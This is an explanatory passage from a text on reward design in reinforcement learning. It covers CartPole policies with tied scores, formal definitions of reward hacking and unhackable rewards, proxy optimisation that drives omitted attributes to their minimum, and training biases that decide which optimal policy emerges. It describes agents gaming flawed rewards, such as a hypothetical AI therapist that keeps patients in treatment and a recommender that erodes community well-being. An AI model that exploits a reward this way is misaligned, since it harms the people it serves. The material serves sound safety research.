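The drifting policy is optimal from CartPole-v1's starting positions but not from every state. If an episode began with the cart 1.5 units to the right, the drifting cart would reach the edge after about 225 steps, while a centre-holding controller could bring it back and score 500. Sutton and Barto's stricter definition requires a policy to be optimal from every state, so it excludes the drifting policy. It still allows policies that park the cart off-centre or rock it back and forth, provided they can return the cart to its usual path from any state where recovery is possible.

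### Longer episodes

At 0.2 units per second, the cart moves 0.004 units per step and reaches the edge at about step 600, only 2 seconds after the usual time limit. With a limit of 1,000 steps and no discounting, it would score about 600, while the others would score 1,000. But a cart that drifts at 0.1 units per second would still earn a perfect score, because it takes 1,200 steps to reach the edge.

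Removing the time limit altogether catches every cart that keeps drifting, but it requires discounting or an average. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that never fails has a return of $1/(1-0.99)=100$. For the cart that fails at step 600, the return is

$$\frac{1-0.99^{600}}{1-0.99}\approx99.76$$

This breaks the tie, but the drifter loses only 0.24%, so it is still near-optimal. By step 600 the discount has shrunk each reward to about 0.0024 of its undiscounted value, so even an endless run of later rewards adds very little to the return.

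A cart with drift speed $v$ reaches the edge after about $120/v$ steps and loses a fraction $\gamma^{120/v}$ of the maximum return. Halving the speed to 0.1 reduces the loss to about 0.0006%. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 greatly increases the loss. The cart that drifts at 0.2 units per second then has a return of about 451 out of a possible 1,000, a loss of 55%. A designer who wants a longer horizon to discourage drifting therefore has to raise the discount factor as well as the time limit.

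Long-run average reward separates the two even more sharply. If no reward follows a failure, any cart that eventually runs off the track averages 0, however slowly it drifts, and a cart that never fails averages 1. But the parked and rocking carts also average 1. They tie with the centre-holder under every horizon and discount factor because they earn the same reward on every step.

### Trained controllers with the same score

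Researchers have trained cartpole controllers that differ in these ways but get the same score. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) wanted controllers simple enough to prove things about. Their method, VIPER, builds a decision tree from examples of a trained neural network's choices. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. VIPER gives more weight to the states where a wrong action would lose the most reward.

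They used a version of cartpole with a top score of 200. They trained one network to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right. It averaged 200 over 100 episodes, and a decision tree with one question matched it. They trained a second controller without the movement to the right, and both the network and the tree taken from it also scored 200, but neither was stable. In control theory, a system is stable if it settles towards a target state from any starting point close enough to that state. Here the target is an upright pole on a motionless cart at the centre.

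Bastani and colleagues then built another tree by copying a conventional controller that uses the equations of motion. This tree also scored 200, and they used a close approximation to the equations to prove that it was stable whenever all four state variables started within 0.03 of the target.

These experiments show that a perfect score doesn't require the cart to stay in one place or settle. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the reward alone, because the stable tree could vary how hard it pushed, whereas the unstable controllers had only two fixed pushes and couldn't have brought the cart to a complete rest under any reward.

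A later tree for CartPole-v1 is simple enough to compare directly with the drift argument. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained trees directly on the reward instead of training them to copy a neural network. Over three training runs, their trees averaged 493.75, about the same as the 492.62 that neural networks averaged when trained with a standard method. In another experiment, trees with only four leaves, or end points, came close to the maximum score.

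Vos and Verwer describe one successful tree in terms of which way the pole leans and which way it is turning, without mentioning the cart's position or speed. For example, if the pole leans left and is turning left, the tree pushes the cart left.

A rule like this can't correct a drift. Two episodes might start with the pole in the same state, but with the cart moving left at 0.05 units per second in one and right at the same speed in the other. Both starts are within CartPole-v1's range. The rule gives the same pushes in both episodes, so the carts' velocities always differ by 0.1 units per second, and after 10 seconds the carts are 1 unit further apart than at the start. The reward doesn't penalise this unless one of them reaches the edge.

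### Other rewards for balancing a pole

Gymnasium has an option that matches the reward in the original implementation by Barto, Sutton and Anderson, who described the cartpole problem in a 1983 paper. This reward is 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the cart or pole fails. All four behaviours in the table return 0 over 500 steps, so all four are optimal under this reward too.

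Without discounting, the penalty of −1 for failure also creates ties between bad policies. The expected return is minus the probability of failing before the time limit, so a policy that always fails at step 10 ties with one that always fails at step 499. The penalty can even reverse the ranking given by the default reward. Suppose one policy always fails at step 499, and another fails at step 10 in half of its episodes and survives in the rest. The first scores higher under the default reward (499 against 255), but the second scores higher under the penalty (−0.5 against −1).

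These differences disappear in endless episodes with a discount factor. If a policy fails at step $T$, the two returns are

$$J_{\text{default}}=\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma},\qquad J_{\text{penalty}}=-\gamma^{T-1}$$

and the first equals $(1+\gamma J_{\text{penalty}})/(1-\gamma)$. One return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so both rewards rank every policy the same way, and slow drifting remains almost free.

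Some rewards do depend on the cart's position. Vos and Verwer used a harder version of the task, in which the pole starts out hanging down and the agent has to swing it up before balancing it. Their reward depends on how vertical the pole is and how close the cart is to the centre, so an agent that parks the cart 2 units away loses some reward on every step.

The tree trained for this task first checks the cart's position. If the cart is more than about 0.9 units from the centre on either side, the tree pushes it back, with one exception. If the cart is moving outwards and the pole leans far outwards and is still turning that way, the tree first moves the cart outwards to catch the pole. The tree prioritises balancing the pole only when the cart is in the middle region.

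The contrast with the four-leaf tree is consistent with the difference between the rewards, but it comes from one example of each, and the swing-up task is harder in other ways. Even the swing-up reward has ties, because the physics and the reward are both symmetric between left and right. A policy that swings the pole up from the left earns the same as its mirror image from the right.

Rewards can also specify a region instead of a point. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, trained neural networks on the swing-up task using a real cart built from standard industrial parts. They used costs, which the controller tries to minimise, instead of rewards:

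| Situation | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Cart in the middle 30% of the track | From 0 with the pole upright to 0.01 with it hanging down |
| Cart elsewhere in the working area | 0.01, whatever the pole is doing |
| Cart close to either end | 0.05 |
| Cart at either end | 1, and the episode stops |

Lange and colleagues chose the numbers so that crashing on purpose would never be the better choice. With their discount factor of 0.98, a penalty of 0.01 on every future step adds up to 0.5, which is less than the penalty of 1 for hitting the end of the track.

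This cost function rules out parking near the edge, but it assigns the same cost to any resting place in the middle 30%. Because the cost there depends only on the pole's angle, a cart could also drift slowly across the region and back with almost no penalty.

They also tested a simpler cost function, which is zero when the cart is in the middle region and the pole is within a wide margin of upright. The formula for the margin allows a lean of up to about 66°, so a pole that wobbles by several degrees scores the same as one that stands almost still.

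With this cost function, four of five training runs produced a controller that could swing the pole up and balance it. With the best controller from each of those four runs, the pole's average lean while balancing was 1.24°, 1.65°, 2.64° and 3.25°. The first cost function, which kept rewarding a straighter pole, succeeded in all five runs, with average leans from 1.25° to 1.69°. The samples are small and each figure comes from a single test, but one would expect a wider spread when the cost function doesn't distinguish between a small wobble and a larger one.

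In a separate experiment, Lange and colleagues took a controller with an average lean of 0.77° and continued training it with the simpler cost function. After two more episodes the lean was 0.85°, and the balance slowly worsened with further training. They attribute this to the missing angle term, since the pole never left the margin and the cost didn't favour a smaller lean inside it. They later restored the angle term inside the margin and narrowed the margin in stages. After 280 episodes of training in total, the average lean was 0.60°.

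The reward also left out effort. Their cart, unlike the one in CartPole-v1, had an action for standing still and, in the later experiments, a range of gentle and strong movements. They wanted smooth controllers because these use less energy and cause less wear, so they added a penalty of 0.001 times the standard step cost for every action other than standing still. Further training with this penalty produced a controller that moved visibly less and balanced slightly better. The cartpole task in the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of test tasks, also scores more than survival.

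### Longer and repeated tests

Two controllers can also get the same score on a short test but earn different rewards over a longer period. This happened in Lange and colleagues' experiments on the real cart. After each training episode, they ran the current controller once for 400 steps, or 20 seconds. They then picked five controllers that had done well in one training run and gave each one five more tests of up to 4 minutes from random starting positions.

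The table gives the averages from the longer tests. A pole counts as upright when it is within 10° of vertical.

| Training episodes | Steps until first upright | Steps until upright for good | Average lean while balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 1.68° |
| 105 | 70.4 | 844.8 | 1.48° |
| 134 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 1.24° |
| 160 | 76.2 | 91.0 | 1.23° |
| 206 | 71.4 | 77.8 | 1.27° |

The controller from episode 105 had looked fine in its original test, but in several of the longer tests it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it. Its other figures didn't show the problem, because it swung the pole up as quickly as the controller from episode 74 and held it straighter while balancing it.

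Dropping the pole lowers the expected return here, unlike parking the cart off-centre in CartPole-v1. The 20-second test didn't reveal this because it was too short or began from too favourable a position. The longer tests changed both the duration and the starting positions, so we can't tell which mattered.

Elsewhere in the same study, some controllers from later in training failed to swing the pole up or hit the end of the track, mostly in tests that began with the cart close to the end. From other starting points, they did about as well as the controllers from just before and after them in training. Lange and colleagues suggest that their cost function may have been part of the cause, because it drew the cart towards the middle early in training, so the controllers got little practice near the ends.

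The controllers also handled disturbances poorly. When the researchers replaced about one action in 20 with a random one, as they did during training to encourage exploration, the pole regularly fell within 20 seconds. This happened even with controllers that otherwise balanced it for several minutes without a mistake.

Some researchers have argued that a controller's form affects how well it works in unfamiliar conditions, such as a longer task. In 2020, Inala and colleagues proposed using small state machines as controllers and reported that they worked better in unfamiliar conditions than neural networks did. Such a controller switches between modes, such as "forward and left" and "back and right" for a car leaving a parking space, when a measurement crosses a threshold.

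Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They argue that neural networks can do as well on the same tests, including Inala and colleagues' parking task, after simple changes to their training. Their clearest example is a car-racing simulator. In an earlier study, three neural networks completed a practice track, averaging 54 seconds per lap, but all three crashed on both unfamiliar test tracks.

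Rajabpour and colleagues halved the weight on forward speed in the reward and trained 30 new networks. Only 13 learned to complete the practice track, and they took 77 seconds per lap. But 76% of those 13 also completed one unfamiliar track, and 69% completed the other. The three faster networks scored higher on the original reward, but a test that recorded only whether a car finished the practice track would have given them the same result as the 13 slower ones.

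## When leaving something out of the reward does harm

CartPole-v1's reward doesn't depend on where the cart comes to rest on the track, so a policy gains nothing by parking it in one place rather than another, as long as it stays clear of the ends. But a racing reward that leaves out tyre wear encourages hard driving, which saves time but wears out the tyres.

The cartpole omission is a case of *indifference*, because pursuing reward doesn't affect the omitted feature. Chance and the details of training determine its value. In the racing example, neglecting the omitted feature earns extra reward, so there is *pressure* on the feature, and optimisation pushes it to a bad value.

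### A vase on one of two routes

Suppose a vase stands at the entrance to the right-hand corridor in the two-corridor building, and the robot knocks it over if it goes that way. As before, the robot gets 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the reward has no term for the vase. The designer would count a broken vase as a loss of 0.5. The table shows what happens as the route lengths change.

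| Steps on the left | Steps on the right (vase) | Return: left, right | Value to the designer: left, right | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.81, 0.31 | May go either way |
| 4 | 3 | 0.729, 0.81 | 0.729, 0.31 | Always break the vase |
| 3 | 4 | 0.81, 0.729 | 0.81, 0.229 | Never break the vase |

When the routes are equally long, the reward is under-specified. Some optimal policies always break the vase, some never do, and others break it with some probability in between. Adding one square to the left route makes the route that breaks the vase the shorter one. Every optimal policy then breaks the vase, so the reward is misspecified, even though neither the reward function nor the designer's preference about the vase has changed. If the extra square is on the right instead, leaving the vase out of the reward does no harm, because the shorter route happens to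 spare the vase.

To tell these cases apart, compare the best return the robot can get if it breaks the vase with the best it can get if it doesn't:

$$\Delta=\max_{\text{vase broken}}J(\pi)-\max_{\text{vase intact}}J(\pi)$$

If $\Delta$ is zero, the reward favors neither breaking the vase nor keeping it intact. If $\Delta$ is positive, the reward favors breaking it, and if $\Delta$ is negative, the reward protects the vase by accident. In the second row, $\Delta$ is 0.081.

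This number measures how much the reward favors doing the damage, not how bad the damage is, so it would still be 0.081 if the vase were priceless. Nobody can calculate $\Delta$ exactly for a complicated system, but a designer can ask whether looking after a feature would take time, energy or anything else that affects the reward.

### The early account of side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a vase in the path of a box-carrying robot to illustrate "negative side effects", one of its five research problems. It describes leaving something out of the reward as implicit indifference, and warns that an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". In this account, the indifference comes from the reward the designer wrote, and the tiny advantage gives the agent an incentive to cause the disruption.

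A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, there may be many other things to break, such as electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to list them all.

They also gave a reason to worry about omitting a feature even when the omission creates no pressure to change it. People have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them, so an accidental change is more likely to make things worse than better. A robot indifferent to the papers on a desk could easily scatter them, but it will seldom sort them by accident.

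A year later, Leike and colleagues included the side-effects problem in their test world with the pushable box, where a small penalty per step favors shorter routes.

### Rewards that merge distinctions without reversing any

A designer might hope to leave out details in such a way that a higher score never means a worse result. Skalse and colleagues worked out when this is possible, in a paper whose conference version has the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is *unhackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains no two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

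$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Two policies can tie under one reward and differ under the other without breaking this condition. A *simplification* has to meet a stricter one. $R_2$ is a simplification of $R_1$ if, for every pair of policies in the set,

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\Rightarrow J_2(\pi)\le J_2(\pi'),\qquad J_1(\pi)=J_1(\pi')\Rightarrow J_2(\pi)=J_2(\pi')$$

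and at least one pair that differs under $R_1$ ties under $R_2$. A simplification can merge distinctions, but it can't reverse them or introduce new ones.

The household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean shows that a reward can be unhackable without being a simplification. If the owner values each clean room at 1, a reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. It is not a simplification, because the owner values cleaning the attic and bedroom as much as cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the robot earns 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

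Now suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, and the reward just counts clean rooms. The reward leaves out some of the owner's preferences, since no two sets of rooms are worth the same to the owner, but it never reverses them, since a set with more rooms is always worth more. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the owner prefers a clean kitchen (3) to a clean attic and bedroom (2.5), but the reward ranks them the other way round. Leaving details out of a reward is harmless only if they never add up to more than the details it keeps.

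When the robot can randomise, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant, so no useful omission passes the test.

The simplest argument for this theorem assumes the robot can toss a coin before it starts and then stick to one plan. If two non-constant rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives a scale from 0 to 1, and every other policy has a position on that scale under each reward. If a policy's two positions differ, the two rewards rank that policy and the mixture halfway between those positions in opposite orders.

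When all three rooms are worth 1, the best policy cleans everything and the worst cleans nothing. "Attic and bedroom" is at position 1 under the reward that counts only those rooms, because it gets the top score of 2, and at position 2/3 under the owner's values. Halfway between these positions is 5/6, which corresponds to cleaning the whole house with probability 5/6 and otherwise doing nothing. Under the two-room reward, that mixture has a lower expected score than "attic and bedroom" (1.67 against 2), but it is worth more to the owner (2.5 against 2).

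A stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, usually can't reproduce such a coin toss. For these policies, the theorem depends on the geometry of occupancy measures. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function acts like an arrow pointing in the direction of higher return. Remove from each arrow the part that gives every policy the same return, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be what remains, rescaled to length 1. If they differ, a small step in the direction $u_1-u_2$ changes the two returns in proportion to

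$$u_1\cdot(u_1-u_2)=1-u_1\cdot u_2>0,\qquad u_2\cdot(u_1-u_2)=u_1\cdot u_2-1<0$$

so the first return rises and the second falls. The only way to avoid this is for the arrows to point in exactly the same direction, which makes the rankings identical.

This argument requires being able to take a small step in any direction without leaving the set of policies. A set is called open if this is possible from every point in it, and the theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. The set of policies that give every action some positive probability is open. The argument also relies on the problem being finite and on rewards depending only on the current state and action. The definition of "hackable" counts every reversal, no matter how small it is or how unlikely it is to come up in training.

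### What the theorem leaves open about optimal policies

Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem also holds when we consider only good policies, meaning those whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, for any $\varepsilon > 0$.

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, only the optimal policies remain. They all have the same return, so the reward can't rank any of them in the wrong order, and the pair is trivially unhackable. The theorem doesn't address whether the optimal policies are acceptable.

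In the vase example with two three-step routes, suppose a robot goes left but has a 1% chance of waiting on each step it spends at the start. Its return is about 0.809, slightly below the 0.81 of a robot that goes right and breaks the vase. The designer strongly prefers the robot that sometimes waits, so the reward is hackable even among policies very close to optimal. Yet going left without waiting is optimal for the reward and is also the best policy for the designer. If the left route has an extra square, every optimal policy breaks the vase, but the theorem classes the reward as hackable in both cases.

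Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an unhackable reward is arguably too strict. Under it, a reward counts as hackable even if the only policy it misjudges is one that does enormous good but scores low, and they remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also say that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. These caveats weaken their conclusion that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable with respect to broad human values. The conclusion follows from their theorem, but it counts reversals that would never matter in practice.

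*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than a chosen base policy. The base policy is an existing way of doing the task, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if an optimal policy for it does worse than the base policy on the true reward. If the base policy in the vase example always goes left, the proxy and the true reward agree on everything it does. But even if the routes are equally long, and so tie under the proxy, an optimal policy can go right and do worse. That is enough to make the proxy hackable under this definition too.

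### Finite sets of policies

If the robot has to choose from a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, a reward can safely ignore some of the distinctions between them. The proof by Skalse and colleagues starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until some pair of policies is about to swap places. At that point the two policies tie, so stopping there gives a reward that merges them without reversing any pair. This is possible because, with finitely many policies, the swaps happen at separate points along the way. In an open set of policies, any change in the arrow's direction, however slight, immediately reverses some pair.

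The published theorem needed a small correction because it required only that the list contain two policies with different occupancy measures. If the list has exactly two such policies and the true reward distinguishes between them, any other non-constant reward must either agree with it or reverse it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the same problem arises whenever all the occupancy measures lie on one line, and adds a condition that rules this case out.

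Even with this correction, there may be little room to simplify. One of Skalse and colleagues' examples has two states and two actions, and therefore four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. For each of the 12, a designer can make only two of the six pairs of policies tie. Making three policies tie always makes the fourth tie as well.

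The finite result may have little practical value, according to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* explains that such rewards exist essentially because a tiny change to the true reward can leave it almost the same on a finite list. This is little help to a designer who wants to leave out most of what people care about.

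### Competition for a shared resource

A reversal between some pair of policies may be trivial, so it helps to know when optimising an incomplete reward leads to a bad result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes and people want more of each, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so raising one leaves less for the others.

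Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could get a higher score by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the reward includes.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. People care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only engagement quality and revenue, which is easy to measure. Community well-being is the hardest of the four to measure. The following numbers fit their constraint, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

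| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy also helps people. Until the split is even, each extra unit of revenue or engagement quality reduces the omitted attributes by less than one unit. After that, it reduces them by more than one, and the system keeps optimising the proxy because its objective doesn't include the loss.

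Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which true utility can fall without limit. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least that much utility is closed and bounded. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition means that going too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, typically because of diminishing returns. With two further technical assumptions, it is enough that the benefit of raising an attribute, relative to the resources required, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

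The proviso about how far an attribute can fall is important because, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, a floor under the omitted attributes can leave people better off than when they started. In the recommender example, if revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 3 each, true utility starts at 10 and still ends at 14.1. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can do harm under those functions too.

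Pressure on a feature does harm when the designer would not have accepted the resulting trade, but it doesn't always make the overall result worse. In another of Neth's examples, there are two features, $x$ and $y$, with $x+y\le5$. True utility is $x+2y$ and the proxy is $y$ alone. Optimising the proxy drives $x$ to its minimum, which is also best for true utility, because each unit of $x$ given up allows another unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much. Similarly, a designer who valued the vase at only 0.05 would want the robot to take the shorter route and break it, because taking the longer route loses 0.081.

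### Paying for the means instead of the end

Designers often reward progress towards a goal because an agent learns slowly if it gets no reward until the end. The reward then leaves out the difference between getting close and finishing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how badly this can go wrong.

The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ on each step and reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where the reward is a large number $M$. After reaching the goal it returns to the common state. The score is the long-run average reward, and the best policy keeps moving through the cycle, for an average of

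$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

With $M=20$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is about 0.19.

Now suppose the designer changes the reward on the stepping stone from −1 to 1, as encouragement. The full cycle has an average proxy reward of about 0.21, but staying on the stepping stone gives 1 on every step, so the optimal policy for the proxy stays there forever. Its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Any proxy reward on the stepping stone above $\epsilon M/(1+\epsilon)$, or about 0.2, has the same effect.

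Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as conflating reward with value, where the value $V_*$ of a state reflects the rewards an optimal policy can expect from there onwards, measured relative to its long-run average. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates the two if, after rescaling by a positive $c$ and shifting by a constant $k$,

$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. The stepping stone has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the goal. In the numerical example, a $\beta$ of just over 0.06 is enough to make stopping there optimal. They prove that however small a fixed degree of conflation is, it produces the worst possible result once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

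Potential-based shaping also rewards progress, but it avoids this trap because the agent can't profit by staying put.

Rewards learned from people's choices can contain the same mistake. A common method assumes that people choose between two short clips of behaviour by the rewards within each clip. In practice, people also consider what is likely to happen after each clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps from the same state, the method can, with unlimited data, learn the value function in place of the reward.

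Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, which used learned rewards for the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player must climb a ladder to get a key, but the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward gave it credit for being there.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward, learned from professional sessions, gives credit when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by building up to longer ones.

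Both cases have the features that make the three-state example so sensitive. The agent can't reach the real goal often, but it can return as often as it likes to a promising state with little true reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too narrow for most real rewards.

### How many omissions matter

Most features that a reward leaves out are unaffected by how the agent earns it, unlike a vase on the shorter route. A reward for carrying a box ignores the colour of the ceiling and the price of copper, and no way of carrying the box affects either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't answer this objection, because their model assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources. They show what happens to features that are coupled to the reward, but not how many features are.

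Skalse and colleagues report that, in experiments from 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five. So a flawed reward doesn't always cause harm. But nine settings chosen to study reward hacking can't show how common it is elsewhere, and not all the flaws were omissions.

The objection is strongest for features that the agent can't influence, and weaker for those that need some care, because care usually takes time. With a discount factor of 0.9, even a one-step pause to move the vase aside reduces the robot's return by 10%. A reward with no discount and no penalty per step removes the incentive to skip such care, unless the agent is short of time or some other resource. Even if a designer can safely leave out a thousand features, leaving out one more can still lead to a disastrous policy.

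Coupling can also change after the designer has checked for it. If the left corridor closes for repairs and the detour adds a step, a reward that was neutral about breaking the vase now favors breaking it. A more capable agent can have the same effect in an unchanged building, for example by finding a shortcut past the vase that earlier versions never discovered.

An error in the reward can slow training even when every optimal policy is acceptable. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case where a bad output gets a proxy reward above the current average but below the best output's. Training can then stall near the bad output, although that output is not optimal.

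## What decides which optimal policy training produces

When several policies earn the same reward, the details of training determine which one the designer gets. A training method may tend to reach one solution even when its objective doesn't distinguish between them, a tendency researchers call implicit bias. Designers choose some of the influences on the result deliberately, such as a bonus for random behaviour, but many are accidental.

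### Luck and exploration

In the two-corridor building, where both three-step routes return 0.81, the robot could learn using a table of estimated action values, all starting at zero. It takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. After each step, the program moves that action's estimate towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next square.

The first time the robot reaches the goal, only the estimate for the last step rises. Each later trip through the same corridor also raises the estimate for the step one square further back, so turning left gets a positive estimate on the third successful trip down the left corridor. If the robot makes that trip before its third successful trip down the right corridor, it turns left in every later episode. Over many runs, about half produce a robot that always goes left and half produce one that always goes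 right. The runs differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

Suppose the robot also takes an occasional random turn, as most learning programs require. It then keeps visiting the right corridor, whose estimated value also climbs towards 0.81. But the estimate for the left corridor started rising earlier and gets more updates, so the robot usually still prefers left.

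An agent also can't learn the value of something it never tries. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by Alex Turner, applies this to the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, passes the value of a distant state back through every state that leads to it, so the agent would eventually go to the other side of the world for a hugely rewarding drug. Real agents try only a small part of what they could do, and an agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

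The architecture of an agent's network and the distribution of its starting weights may shape how the agent explores before any training. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) gives early theoretical and experimental support for this hypothesis. The agent's first actions supply the first data it learns from.

When training covers only a few situations, policies that would behave differently in new ones can earn the same reward. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes a racing drone trained on a single track whose first turn went right. On an unfamiliar track, the drone turned right again and crashed. Turning right first and turning towards the next gate earn the same reward on the training track, so the reward could not rule out the wrong habit.

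### Starting weights and architecture

A small example shows how a controller's form can affect which optimal policy training produces. The controller multiplies two sensor readings by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. The sensors always agree in training, and the task requires $w_1+w_2=2$, so weights of 1 and 1 do as well as 2 and 0. Training starts with $w_1=0.3$ and $w_2=0.1$.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the adjustable numbers in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here it adds the same amount to both weights and stops at 1.1 and 0.9. Suppose a second controller computes each weight as the square of an adjustable number. The larger weight then grows faster, which keeps their ratio fixed, and training stops at 1.5 and 0.5. Both controllers are perfect in training, but if the second sensor fails and reads zero, the first controller supplies 55% of the required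 response and the second controller supplies 75%. Swapping the starting weights would change these figures to 45% and 25%.

Larger models behave similarly. *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that the selected solution can depend on both the optimisation method and the architecture. For example, convolutional and fully connected linear networks can represent the same functions, but training favours different ones in each. *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (2026) constructs a model and dataset where the kind of solution training favours depends on which of two regions the starting weights are in. These results come from supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

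In reinforcement learning, starting weights can determine whether training reaches an optimal policy. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example with a single choice among a few actions. From some starting weights, the best action's probability ends up below 5% of another action's, however long training lasts.

### Entropy regularisation

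Some designers add a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration, and this bonus also breaks ties. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy of a policy in state $s$ is $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The new objective is

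$$J_\tau(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(r_t+\tau\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\bigr)\right]$$

where the number $\tau$, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this objective is the soft-optimal policy:

$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_\tau(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_\tau(s,a')/\tau}},\qquad V_\tau(s)=\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q_\tau(s,a)/\tau}$$

with $Q_\tau(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma V_\tau(s')]$. These equations have the same structure as those for $Q^*$, but a soft maximum replaces the ordinary one, so several good actions in a state are worth slightly more than one.

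The regularised problem has a single solution. Suppose two policies with different occupancy measures tied for the best score. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a third policy. Its expected reward is the average of theirs, because return is linear in the occupancy measure, but its entropy bonus is higher than the average of theirs. The third policy would therefore score higher than both, which contradicts the assumption that they had the best score.

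In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove that the optimal policy is unique for a more general version of the problem, including problems with continuous states and actions. They also prove that the same policy is best from every starting state, which removes the freedom that ordinary optimal policies have in states they never visit.

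The following example shows which policy results from the bonus. At the start, the robot can turn left, turn right or leave the building. The left passage leads straight to the goal. The right passage splits after one step into two corridors that also lead there. All three routes are the same length. Reaching the goal earns 1, leaving earns 0, and rewards are not discounted.

At the split, both corridors are worth 1, so the soft value there is $\tau\log(2e^{1/\tau})=1+\tau\log2$. At the start, turning left has weight $e^{1/\tau}$, turning right has weight $2e^{1/\tau}$, and leaving has weight 1. Each action's probability is its weight divided by the total.

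| Temperature | Turn left | Turn right | Leave | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 59.4% | 10.9% | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 31.9% | 63.8% | 4.3% | 0.957 |
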